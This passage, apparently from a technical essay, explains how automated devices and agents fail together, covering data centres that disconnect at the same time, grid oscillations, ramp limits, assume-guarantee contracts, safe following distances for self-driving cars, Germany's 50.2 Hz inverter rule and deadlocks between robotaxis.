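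The amplitude of the frequency swings grew substantially in the Nordic and British grids and slightly in continental Europe. Calculations using British data on inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machines provide, showed that the underlying power swings had not grown significantly. The frequency swings had grown because the grid lost inertia as wind and solar power replaced conventional generators. A device can therefore become more disruptive without any change to its software.

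The researchers also tested the role of clocks. In two buildings on the campus, demand peaked just after the start of each minute for over three months. In a third building, with a UPS from a different manufacturer, the peak drifted slowly. When the researchers switched on internet clock synchronisation for that UPS, the drift grew to about 5–7 seconds a day, in jumps around midnight. Synchronisation was therefore not enough to tie that UPS's self-tests to the minute. Hartmann and colleagues infer that the controller reschedules its tests every day from a new starting point.

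The test shows that the manufacturer's scheduling rule matters as well as the clock. It doesn't directly show that network clocks align batteries across a continent. The argument for that depends on the steady timing in the other two buildings and in the grids.

Hartmann and colleagues do not rule out other contributors. A smart baking oven that sets its clock over the internet also drew power in regular peaks. Computers could contribute because they run scheduled tasks, but neither a laptop nor campus buildings with a computing centre and no UPS showed the pattern. Hydroelectric turbines may amplify it through resonance. At Schaefstall in Bavaria, the pattern was unusually strong at certain hours, possibly because of nearby factories or hydro plants. The researchers showed that UPS self-tests can produce the pattern, but they traced the currents on only one campus, so they cannot say what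 share of it the tests cause worldwide.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

Shared thresholds have had much larger effects. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried to restore it three times from each end, as configured, which caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

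Many data centres in the area counted such dips. Typically, a site switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of the total loss of about 1,500 MW left the grid, and it did not return for hours. The loss was spread over about 60 connection points and none lost more than 85 MW, according to Bauer (2025), so no single site would have stood out as a danger. The line controls and the dip counters both worked as designed, and most of the loss came from how their timings combined.

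On 22 July 2026 a loose conductor caused a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in the area. This time about 3,800 MW of load disconnected, the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. The first wave, of 2,970 MW, raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the total. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the frequency reached 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

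Because there was a second wave, this event was a feedback loop as well as a case of synchronisation. The second wave was 37% as large as the first, so by a crude measure the loop gain was 0.37, and the sequence died out. A future sequence might not, because sites respond at thresholds rather than in proportion to the voltage. A slightly higher voltage might have had no further effect, or it might have crossed the limit of another large group of sites.

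PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. That sensitivity protects the owners' computers and cooling equipment against damage and outages. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, blames designs copied from one site to the next, which would explain why so many disconnected at the same time. The problem extends beyond Virginia. Mughees and colleagues list 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large electronic loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, dropped more than 100 MW. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert about computing loads.

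ESIG, a non-profit group of grid specialists, draws a parallel with the 2003 North American blackout. Each generator's protection settings made sense individually, but together they took huge amounts of generation offline.

*Managing Risks from Large Digital Loads Using Coordinated Grid-Forming Storage Network* (Kundu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) simulates how data centres might start a similar cascade. A standard 68-node test grid stayed stable after a brief fault. When the same fault was repeated with five data-centre loads added, four of the loads disconnected within about a second, and three large generators followed. The grid lost 6.8 gigawatts of generation and automatically cut off 5.4 gigawatts of other customers' demand.

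Batteries prevented the collapse only in some arrangements. With 1.84 gigawatts of batteries at the data centres, fewer data centres disconnected, but the generators still tripped. The same capacity spread over 57% of the grid's load points kept the grid stable only if the batteries coordinated with one another. With a battery at every load point, the grid survived without coordination. The model of the data centres was simple, so the comparison between arrangements is more informative than the exact percentages.

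### Data centres that make the grid oscillate

A data centre can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. If its demand rises and falls rhythmically, it can cause a *forced oscillation*, a swing in the grid that lasts as long as an outside source drives it. The swing is largest when the rhythm is close to one at which the grid naturally oscillates.

Training an AI model can make a site's power demand oscillate. Tens of thousands of processors calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. During a pause, the site's power can fall from near its maximum towards an idle level of 20–25% within seconds, according to Mughees and colleagues. Chatterjee (2026) gives two frequency ranges to watch, 0.1–1 Hz and 5–59 Hz.

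Operators have recorded oscillations from large electronic loads, though they have not always found the cause. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports two cases from Texas in 2024, one of about 40 MW in July and one of about 50 MW from peak to trough, at 23 Hz, in October. The 23 Hz oscillation began when the load reached about 320 MW (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads*). One would expect a sudden start at a certain level of demand if the gain of a control loop had passed 1, so this may not have been a forced oscillation. In Virginia, investigators traced a months-long oscillation of about 14.7 Hz to a single data-centre campus. Mughees and colleagues do not give its size in megawatts, and Zhao and Zhao (2026) describe its mechanism as still unclear.

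Ko and Zhu (2026), in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, calculate the combined effect of several sites. If all the sites fluctuate at the same frequency with the worst possible timing, their effects add directly, so sixteen equal sites cause a swing 16 times as large as one site would. If their timing is random and independent, the squares of their effects add instead, and the swing is typically only 4 times as large. Ko and Zhu's simulations also show that moving the same total fluctuation to less sensitive parts of a grid can substantially reduce the oscillation.

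### What carries over to learning agents

All of these incidents involved automatic controllers with fixed rules rather than learning agents. Some of the data centres may have been running AI models, but protection equipment triggered the disconnections, and a timer triggered the battery self-tests. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often learning agents would do something similar.

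A feedback loop with a gain of 1.5 makes a disturbance grow whether the agents follow a formula, a learned policy or the output of a language model. Common triggers can also synchronise any of these agents, and learning agents may add new triggers. For example, several owners might use the same underlying model, or their agents might train on the same price history and settle on the same cheapest hour.

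The gain is harder to predict for learning agents. An engineer can work out a fixed controller's response from its settings, as NERC's investigators did when data-centre owners explained the three-dip rule. A learned response may have no such setting, and it can change after an update or in conditions the agent has never met. Learning might also help, since an agent penalised for its own overshoots has a reason to react less strongly. But it is an open question whether a whole population of agents would learn this before causing damage, and it cannot be resolved from the grid incidents.

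### Warning signs in measurements

An operator can often estimate the loop gain without access to any agent's software by comparing the sizes of successive swings after a disturbance. If demand overshoots by 100 MW, then by 80 MW in the other direction, then by 64 MW, the gain is about 0.8. In the price example, 16 agents would produce this gain, and four more would raise it to the limit of 1. If the gain rises over several months, the operator has reason to act while disturbances still fade.

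A shared clock shows up as a pattern with an exact period, such as a minute or an hour. The pattern may be invisible in the raw data, so the averaging that Hartmann and colleagues used is a good way to look for it. Shared thresholds show up as several sites changing state within about a second of each other after a minor fault. These small events deserve attention even if the grid copes easily, because the number of sites with the same setting may be growing.

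Detecting faster oscillations also requires faster sampling. A meter must take more than 46 samples a second to detect a 23 Hz oscillation, and one taking only 30 could show a false oscillation at 7 Hz instead.

Engineers can easily mistake a forced oscillation for an unstable loop. Vanfretti (2026) studied power swings at a substation that served a data centre. The swings looked like a stability problem because engineers had noticed them after a nearby line went out of service, but data from a longer period showed that the load was cycling. Retuning the grid's controllers would not stop a load from cycling, so records from before the supposed trigger are worth checking first.

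### Random delays, slower responses and ramp limits

*Random delays* break up synchronised actions. If the 10,000 car chargers each waited a random time of up to ten minutes after midnight, demand would rise by about 7 MW a minute instead of jumping by 70 MW. Charging would start five minutes later on average, and a car that needs the whole cheap period would do a little of its charging at the higher rate.

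Delaying battery self-tests does almost no harm. Suppose 1,000 batteries each draw 10 kW for one second in every minute. If they all start together, they cause a 10 MW spike, but if each starts at its own random second, their combined draw averages only about 0.17 MW. Hartmann and colleagues recommend offsetting the tests and point out that one manufacturer already changes the offset daily. Offsetting only helps if the offset differs between devices, since batteries that all moved to the same new second would still draw power at the same time.

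Random delays are less suitable for protecting equipment, because waiting can damage it. Data centres could vary their thresholds instead, with some sites moving to backup power after three dips and others after five. The sites that stay on the grid longest would bear more of the risk, so their owners may want something in return.

*Slower responses* reduce the loop gain. If the 30 agents in the price example moved only halfway to their target in each round, the gain would fall from 1.5 to 0.25. Letting a random half of the agents respond in each round would have the same effect on average. However, the agents would also react more slowly in an emergency. If a power station failed and the price rose by €10, they would cut 150 MW in the next round instead of 300.

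A setting that is slow enough today may also become too fast as more agents join. Half steps, for example, stop working at 60 agents, where the gain returns to 1. Each owner also has a reason to speed up its own agent and rely on others to keep theirs slow, because an agent that responds slowly buys expensive power for longer.

*Limits on ramp rate* restrict how fast an agent may change its power. Ko and Zhu cite existing limits of 10–60 MW a minute, and one of 0.5 MW a second. At 0.5 MW a second, a load that cycles once a second can swing by only 0.25 MW, because it has half a second to move in each direction. Slower cycles allow larger swings, up to 25 MW for a cycle of 100 seconds.

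Under the same limit, a data centre would take ten minutes to bring a 300 MW training job to full power. To handle the job's short pauses, the site would have to smooth its demand with batteries, keep drawing power for useless work, or train more slowly. If the limit also applied to grid batteries, it would slow useful responses, since a battery able to supply 50 MW almost at once would need 100 seconds to reach that output.

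Ramp limits can make it safer for a site to reconnect after protection equipment has disconnected it, though they do not prevent the disconnection. NERC advises grid operators to agree reconnection ramp rates with large loads. These limits must account for how many sites will reconnect at once. With a single limit of 60 MW a minute for the whole 1,260 MW that disconnected in July 2024, the return would have taken at least 21 minutes. If each of the 60 or so connection points had its own limit of 60 MW a minute, all of them could have been back in less than a minute and a half without any site breaking the rule.

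## Setting limits each agent can keep alone

An agent can keep to a ramp limit or wait a random delay without knowing what any other agent plans to do. Most road rules and grid rules work this way, which suits agents with rival owners. But such a limit may protect nobody unless the other agents keep theirs. For example, a car can safely follow another at 40 metres only if the car in front doesn't stop instantly.

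Computer scientists analyse such arrangements with *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each agent guarantees to stay within certain limits as long as the others stay within theirs. The system operator can then check whether the guarantees together make the whole system safe, and doesn't need to know anything else about the agents' software.

### When promises combine

The agents' individual limits must add up to no more than the shared equipment can handle. The ten chargers described earlier each stayed within 50 kilowatts but together overloaded a 400-kilowatt transformer. If each had stayed within 40 kilowatts, they could not have overloaded it.

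The outcome is less obvious when each promise depends on the other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two tiny programs. The first controls a number c, the second controls a number d, and both numbers start at 0. The first program repeatedly copies d into c, while the second copies c into d. The first can therefore guarantee that c always equals 0, provided that d does, and the second can guarantee the same about d, provided that c does.

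Both numbers stay at 0, even though the reasoning looks circular. For anything to go wrong, one program would have to break its promise first, while the other was still keeping its own. Neither program can be the first, so neither promise is ever broken.

The earlier argument fails if the same programs instead promise that c will *eventually* equal 1 if d does, and that d will eventually equal 1 if c does. Each program keeps its promise by copying the other's output, yet both numbers stay at 0 forever. These promises are liveness properties, which require only that something eventually happ ­en, so there is no first breach to rule out. Two cars at a narrow bridge will likewise wait forever if each crosses only after the other has crossed.

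Circular promises are therefore sound under four conditions:

- Together, they imply the safety property that the operator cares about.
- Each promise is itself a safety property.
- Each agent keeps its promise at least until another agent has broken one.
- All the promises hold at the start.

The third condition rules out pre-emptive action. If a charging controller exceeds its limit because it predicts that its neighbour is about to do the same, it has broken its promise first, even if the prediction was right.

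An operator could avoid circularity by allowing each agent only those actions that are safe whatever the others do. This can be wasteful. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this with an example in which two agents have two actions each and only one of the four combinations is unsafe. Suppose a cable can supply one charger at full power and another at half power, but not two at full power. Neither charger could ever use full power, because the other might be using it too. If the second charger guarantees that it will stay at half power, the first can safely use full power.

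Adalat and colleagues check a whole set of such promises at once, which lets learning agents rely on one another in a circle. An earlier method, by Brorholt and colleagues, put the agents in order and let each rely only on those before it. In the new method, the agents learn which of the approved sets of promises earns the team the most. However, these agents share an objective. Two rival depots would each want the other to promise half power, and proving that either promise is safe would not decide which depot should make it.

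### A safe following distance

The best-known limits for self-driving cars come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company. They call their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. They concede that no car can guarantee to stay out of accidents, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from driving into it. They propose instead that a car should never cause an accident and should be able to cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

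One of the model's five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The rear car must therefore keep enough distance to avoid a collision in the worst case. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rear car's maker has assumed it might. The rear car accelerates until it responds, then brakes at a rate its maker can guarantee.

Let v be the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b the least braking that the rear car guarantees, and B the greatest braking that the rear car's maker assumes the front car can do. B is larger than b.

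1. During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ².
2. It is then moving at v + aρ, and needs another (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop.
3. The front car travels w² / 2B before it stops.

The safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the rear car is faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

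Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and guarantees to brake at 4 m/s² or more. It travels 10.4 metres during the response time, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs 57.8 metres to stop, which makes 68.2 metres in total. The safe gap then depends on what its maker assumes about the front car:

| Assumed hardest braking by the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Safe gap |
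|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 48 m |
| Stops dead | 0 m | 68 m |

If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² but the rear car's maker assumes no more than 6, the rear car keeps a gap of 35 metres, which is 8 metres too short. In the worst case it hits the front car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The rear car would still stop in time if it braked at 4.7 m/s² instead of the guaranteed 4, so the wrong assumption uses up the safety margin and may go unnoticed for years.

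The distance alone doesn't prevent a crash, because another car's actions can make the gap unsafe. The model therefore includes a *proper response*. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may not exceed the acceleration limit during its response time. It must then brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it may not start while the gap is unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds in this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and the proper response prevents a collision whenever the gap is unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the result for cars in a single lane.

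The proof extends to a road full of cars because each car can work out a limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. This works only if the limits never contradict each other. If a front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. The model avoids this by making only the rear car in each pair responsible for keeping a safe distance.

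In the example, raising the response time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the gap from 43 to 63 metres. This matters for work such as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), because a car that relies on remote computing may have to wait for a reply.

### What a maker may assume

In this example, the rear car's maker chose 8 m/s² as the hardest the front car would brake, though nothing bound the front car to that limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because the values determine what road users may expect of one another.

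The industry has so far agreed on which assumptions to make, but not on their numerical values. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the behaviours that developers must assume limits for in each of several driving situations. When a car follows another, the developer must assume how hard the vehicle ahead might brake at most. When another vehicle is behind, the developer must also assume how fast it might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how slowly it might respond.

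The assumptions have to cover what is "reasonably foreseeable". In its overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines this as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For example, a pedestrian could leap into the road at any moment, but drivers do not plan for that every time they pass one.

Two makers can follow the standard and still choose different values. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) explains how to choose values, update them as a traffic situation develops, and validate the choice. Regulators have occasionally specified values themselves. According to the 2022 overview, a German regulation allows makers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example, that would mean a gap of 48 metres.

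IEEE's working group warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system and does not cover errors in perception and prediction. A road authority could address part of the remaining problem by asking every maker to list the most extreme behaviour its own cars may show and the most extreme behaviour it assumes of others. By comparing the lists, the authority could find mismatches before the cars share a road, such as one car that may brake at 8 m/s² and another whose maker assumes that others brake at no more than 6 m/s².

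### Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

When two agents approach each other, both can act to prevent a collision, so they need a rule for dividing the duty. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety provides one for cars that meet head-on in a lane. Both must brake, but the car on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose both are moving at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration limit as before. If the car in its proper lane is guaranteed to brake at 2 m/s² or more and the other at 4 m/s² or more, they need 38 and 22 metres to stop, so the safe distance between them is 60 metres.

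*Control barrier functions* are a more general tool, which engineers also use for robots and aircraft. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the standard theory. The designer chooses a function h that measures the safety margin, so that h is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The agents may then take only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the less of it is left, the more slowly it must shrink.

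Suppose two factory robots approach each other along an aisle and must stay at least 2 metres apart. When they are 12 metres apart, the margin h is 10 metres. With γ at 0.5 per second, they may close the distance at up to 5 m/s. When they are 4 metres apart, h is 2 metres and the limit is 1 m/s. However small the margin becomes, it takes at least 1.4 seconds to halve, so it never reaches zero.

A *safety filter* applies the condition. The robot's own software proposes an action and, if necessary, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition. The proposal can come from a learned controller, because the safety argument depends only on the filter. Robots cannot change speed instantly, so *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that limits acceleration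 and forces the closing speed towards zero as the margin runs out.

The limit of 5 m/s applies to both robots together. They can divide it in advance, for example into 2.5 m/s each, or 4 m/s for a heavy robot and 1 m/s for a nimble one. Each robot then needs to know only its own share and the distance between them, not the other's plans. *GJK-CBF* (2026) gives the mathematics of such a split for robots of any convex shape, but it assumes perfect communication, so both robots use the same data. Without communication, their sensors may measure different distances.

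The makers of two robots may also disagree about the shares. If each maker believes its robot is the heavy one, the robots approach each other at 8 m/s instead of 5 and may be unable to brake in time. A factory manager can prevent this by setting the shares in the site rules.

Agents that have not agreed on shares can plan for the worst case. In *Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2025), robots receive their neighbours' positions but not their intended movements, and use a worst-case prediction of those movements in their calculations. Kim and colleagues warn that treating neighbours as worst-case obstacles loses the benefit of robots avoiding each other, and can make robots too cautious or leave them stuck in a crowd.

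Under fixed shares, an agent with several neighbours may have no action that meets all its shares at once. Sah and Keshavan (2026) measure this weakness in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*. They also prove that any division of the duty preserves safety, even one that changes from moment to moment, as long as the shares add up to the whole and each agent meets its own.

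They simulated 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. In fleets of unequal vehicles, these were the results:

| How the duty was divided | Control steps in which a vehicle could not meet its shares | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51% | 118 of 160 |
| By each vehicle's capability | 49% | 121 of 160 |
| By continuous optimisation | 6% | 24 of 160 |

The optimised division did nearly as well as a single central filter for all the vehicles, which failed in 5.6% of steps. But the division needs a computer that knows every vehicle's state and broadcasts new shares at each step. Rival robotaxis have no such computer, so the first two rows are closer to their situation. Few streets are as crowded as the simulated square, though. With equal shares, the failure rate rose from 29% of steps with 6 vehicles to 68% with 12.

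The second row conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found fewer violations when the more manoeuvrable robots took on more of the duty. They tested this with up to 30 simulated robots and five real ones. Sah and Keshavan's vehicles could accelerate only in the direction they were facing, which may explain part of the difference. A factory manager would have to test a division of duty with the factory's own robots, at the density expected on the floor.

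### Grid connection rules and the 50.2 Hz problem

On a power grid, connection rules serve the same purpose as following distances on a road. They set how equipment must behave to be connected. A solar inverter can follow them on its own because it needs only its own measurements of frequency and voltage. The grid operator relies on every generator to stay connected during ordinary disturbances. According to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, several countries now require new small generators to be able to stay connected at frequencies between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz.

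Germany's earlier rule was much stricter. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, writes that from 2005/2006 generators on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was reasonable for a single installation, because an unusual frequency is a sign that a fault has cut a street off from the main grid, and solar panels that keep the street's cables live can then endanger people. Solar power was also negligible at the time, so losing it would hardly have affected the grid.

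By 2011 the same rule covered enough panels to endanger the European grid. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, puts the capacity that could have shut down at once at around 9 gigawatts, while the reserves of the whole interconnected grid could cover only 3 gigawatts. The frequency is practically the same from Portugal to Poland, so inverters across Germany would have reached the 50.2 Hz threshold together. Generation exceeds demand at that frequency, so a small cut in solar output would have helped, but losing 9 gigawatts would have turned the surplus into a far larger shortage.

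The grid frequency came close to the disconnection limit on 13 December 2011, when it rose from 50.05 to 50.16 Hz in under half an hour. It was almost midnight, so solar panels were producing nothing. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* (2012) did not rule out a similar rise in daylight.

Every inverter had followed the rule, but the first of the four conditions failed because compliance no longer ensured a safe grid once there were enough inverters. The rule did not limit the total capacity that could disconnect at the same frequency, so the danger grew as more inverters were installed.

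*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German network technology forum FNN, recommended two changes to solar inverters. Those with suitable controls would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. The others would still cut off abruptly, but at different frequencies for different types of inverter. Either way, the grid would lose solar power in small steps.

About 315,000 installations needed the change, and most required a visit because few allowed remote maintenance. FNN estimated that the work would cost €65–175 million, or roughly €200–550 per installation, and take about three years. Installations of up to 10 kilowatts, such as those on family homes, were exempt. The retrofit became law in July 2012, but by 2014 it had fallen behind schedule, according to pv magazine (2014), partly because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part.

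Other thresholds had the same flaw. BMWi reports that wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would have disconnected if the frequency had fallen to 49.5 Hz, and that about 21,000 of them needed new settings.

The German retrofit alone was also not enough, because the shared state extends beyond Germany. The original rule did not limit the total installed capacity with a 50.2 Hz cut-off. ENTSO-E calculated that continental Europe could tolerate about 6 gigawatts of such capacity. Even after retrofits in Germany and Italy, about 8.2 gigawatts would remain. ENTSO-E proposed dividing the tolerable amount among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any retrofit, so that countries that had acted early would not be at a disadvantage.

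### Caution, wrong assumptions and progress

Limits that guard against bad behaviour by others reduce capacity. If every car in the earlier example is 5 metres long and keeps a gap of 43 metres at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour. With gaps of 35 metres, it would carry 1,800. If makers had to assume that the car in front might stop dead, it would carry fewer than 1,000.

Proponents respond by choosing reasonable limits and varying them with the conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars, which respond faster than people. This helps only if the car can detect the conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that variability and uncertainty make it hard to guarantee safety while leaving a car enough freedom to drive. If there might be ice under the rear car but not the front one, the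 rear car's maker may be able to guarantee only 2 m/s² of braking, and the 43-metre gap becomes 101 metres. Few roads have room for that, so in practice the car would have to slow down.

Because caution lengthens gaps, carmakers also have an incentive to underestimate how hard the car in front can brake. A maker that assumes 6 m/s² instead of 8 can follow more closely, leaving less room for others to cut in, while the passengers of the car in front bear part of the risk. Competition could therefore push the assumed value down even if every maker would prefer a common, safer one. Publishing the assumptions makes this visible, and a legal minimum removes the advantage if someone outside the companies enforces it.

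A correct rule can also discourage helpful exceptions. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety may blame a car for departing from the proper response even when doing so benefits other road users. The model's fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

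The objection about progress is harder to answer, because a car that never moves keeps every limit in this section. Sah and Keshavan explicitly leave deadlock out of their guarantee. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) treats avoiding deadlock as a separate requirement. Every safety filter is working correctly in a deadlock, which the paper defines as a state in which all the robots have stopped, their filtered commands are zero, and none has cleared the conflict area.

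Some recent designs aim for progress without communication. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), each robot keeps to its preferred path and changes only its speed, using the positions and velocities it measures nearby. The method worked in hardware experiments and large simulations. Earlier deadlock results for barrier functions covered only small groups and needed central information or joint planning. The new method has not yet been shown to work when only some of the robots use it, as on a street shared by rival fleets. Until it has, an operator that approves agents for keeping their limits needs to test separately whether they can keep making progress.

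## Allocating space and preventing standoffs

Cars that obey every safety limit can still block one another, and robotaxis have done so on public streets. The evidence for these standoffs varies widely in quality.

In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck together on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. According to the fullest account, a user's repost of a short news item on 凤凰网, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on and the Cybercab was also caught in the jam. The person who filmed the scene said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed and moved up again without clearing the way. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) shows the video and names the three makes, but gives no city or cause. The only evidence of how the cars moved is therefore the video and the description from the person who filmed it. Neither account includes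 a statement from the companies or explains how long the standoff lasted, how it ended or whether remote staff stepped in.

The evidence is better for the standoff among three Waymos in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, because Waymo confirmed part of it. The strongest source, KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, quotes the company as saying that two of its cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. Both were empty. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that roadside staff later drove them back to the depot manually.

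The evidence for the third car's role comes from video. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes the car as coming the other way and appearing to stop when it sensed the other two. The video begins after those two made contact, so it doesn't show which one hit the other or whether they had been waiting for each other beforehand.

The cars probably stayed put because of how Waymo handles contact. When a car detects an abnormal force, it comes to a controlled stop and remote staff review its sensor data, according to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*. The staff can suggest a route but cannot steer the car, so a field team may have to go to it. Conrad, who places the scene at Kearny and Vallejo Streets, writes that a service worker got the turning car to back out.

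The San Francisco blockage began with a minor collision, whereas the Austin cars seem to have been unable to settle which should go first. A right-of-way rule might have helped in Austin, but it would not have restarted the San Francisco cars, which had stopped because they touched.

Austin has had at least two other standoffs between rival makes. A Tesla and a Waymo once needed about five minutes to get past each other at a narrow gap, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. For the November 2026 case, Alvarez relies on photos and comments from the Cybercab's passenger. The Cybercab could not reverse because a Waymo was behind it.

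### How a deadlock forms

A deadlock is a cycle in which each party waits for the next. At an American four-way stop, the car that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has another car on its right, so when all four obey the rule, none of them moves.

Human drivers break the tie by waving or creeping forward. Fortune (2025) reports that a resident saw five Waymo cars crowding one junction during the San Francisco power cut, when the cars were following this rule. The cars may have been repeatedly yielding to one another, or they may have been waiting for Waymo's remote staff, who had a backlog.

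Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani set out four conditions for deadlock in *System Deadlocks* (1971), a paper about computer programs that compete for memory and devices. All four must hold at once, so removing any one of them prevents a deadlock. They carry over directly to two cars on a one-lane street:

| Condition | On a one-lane street | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use a resource at a time | Two cars cannot occupy the same stretch | A passing bay or a wider road |
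| Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more | Each car occupies its own end and waits for the other end | Entering only after reserving the whole stretch |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | Neither car reverses, and nobody can make it | A duty to reverse, or a person with the power to move a car |
| Circular wait: each agent waits for the next, in a closed chain | A waits for B, and B waits for A | One-way traffic, or a fixed order of priority |

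Each remedy has a drawback. A passing bay takes land, and a one-way street makes some trips longer. Reserving the whole stretch leaves part of it empty while one car crosses. Reversing works only if the space behind the car is free, and the Cybercab in November had no free space behind it.

The October standoff may not have been a strict deadlock, because at least two of the cars were moving. Computer scientists use the term *livelock* for agents that keep acting but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. Letting cars reverse removes the third condition, but if both reverse and then both come forward, they are back where they started. Tools such as STCLocker look for deadlocks in simulation, and CoSafe intervenes when a conflict develops, but the agents still need a way to end up in different roles.

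### Why identical agents get stuck

Cars running identical software can get into standoffs just as bad as those between rival makes. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, published in August 2026, opens with news reports of cars from a single company blocking one another at a narrow junction and in a car park.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, explain the problem with two robots that start in the same zone, with one charging bay to the west and another to the east. Each bay has room for one robot. If both robots run the same program and perceive the same situation, they choose the same bay. Giving both robots a better program doesn't help, because they would still make the same choice. Two identical cars facing each other in a corridor have the same problem if their program is to claim priority,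 because both will claim it.

Robots with different programs can also fail, since each may have settled on an outcome that the other does not accept. A robot that meets unfamiliar robots has to handle both cases without knowing in advance whether they share its program.

Tossing a coin would help a little. If each robot picks a bay at random, the two choose different bays half the time and need two attempts on average. For cars, though, a failed attempt can mean both pull out at once. Qi and colleagues object that random disturbances don't guarantee a resolution and may break safety constraints.

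Their alternative is to keep every acceptable outcome open and let the encounter decide. Each robot keeps a number, which they call its *opinion*. A positive opinion means the west bay and a negative one means the east bay. For a short time before the robots commit themselves, the opinions change according to this equation:

rate of change of zᵢ = −3zᵢ + 3 tanh(3(zᵢ − zⱼ))

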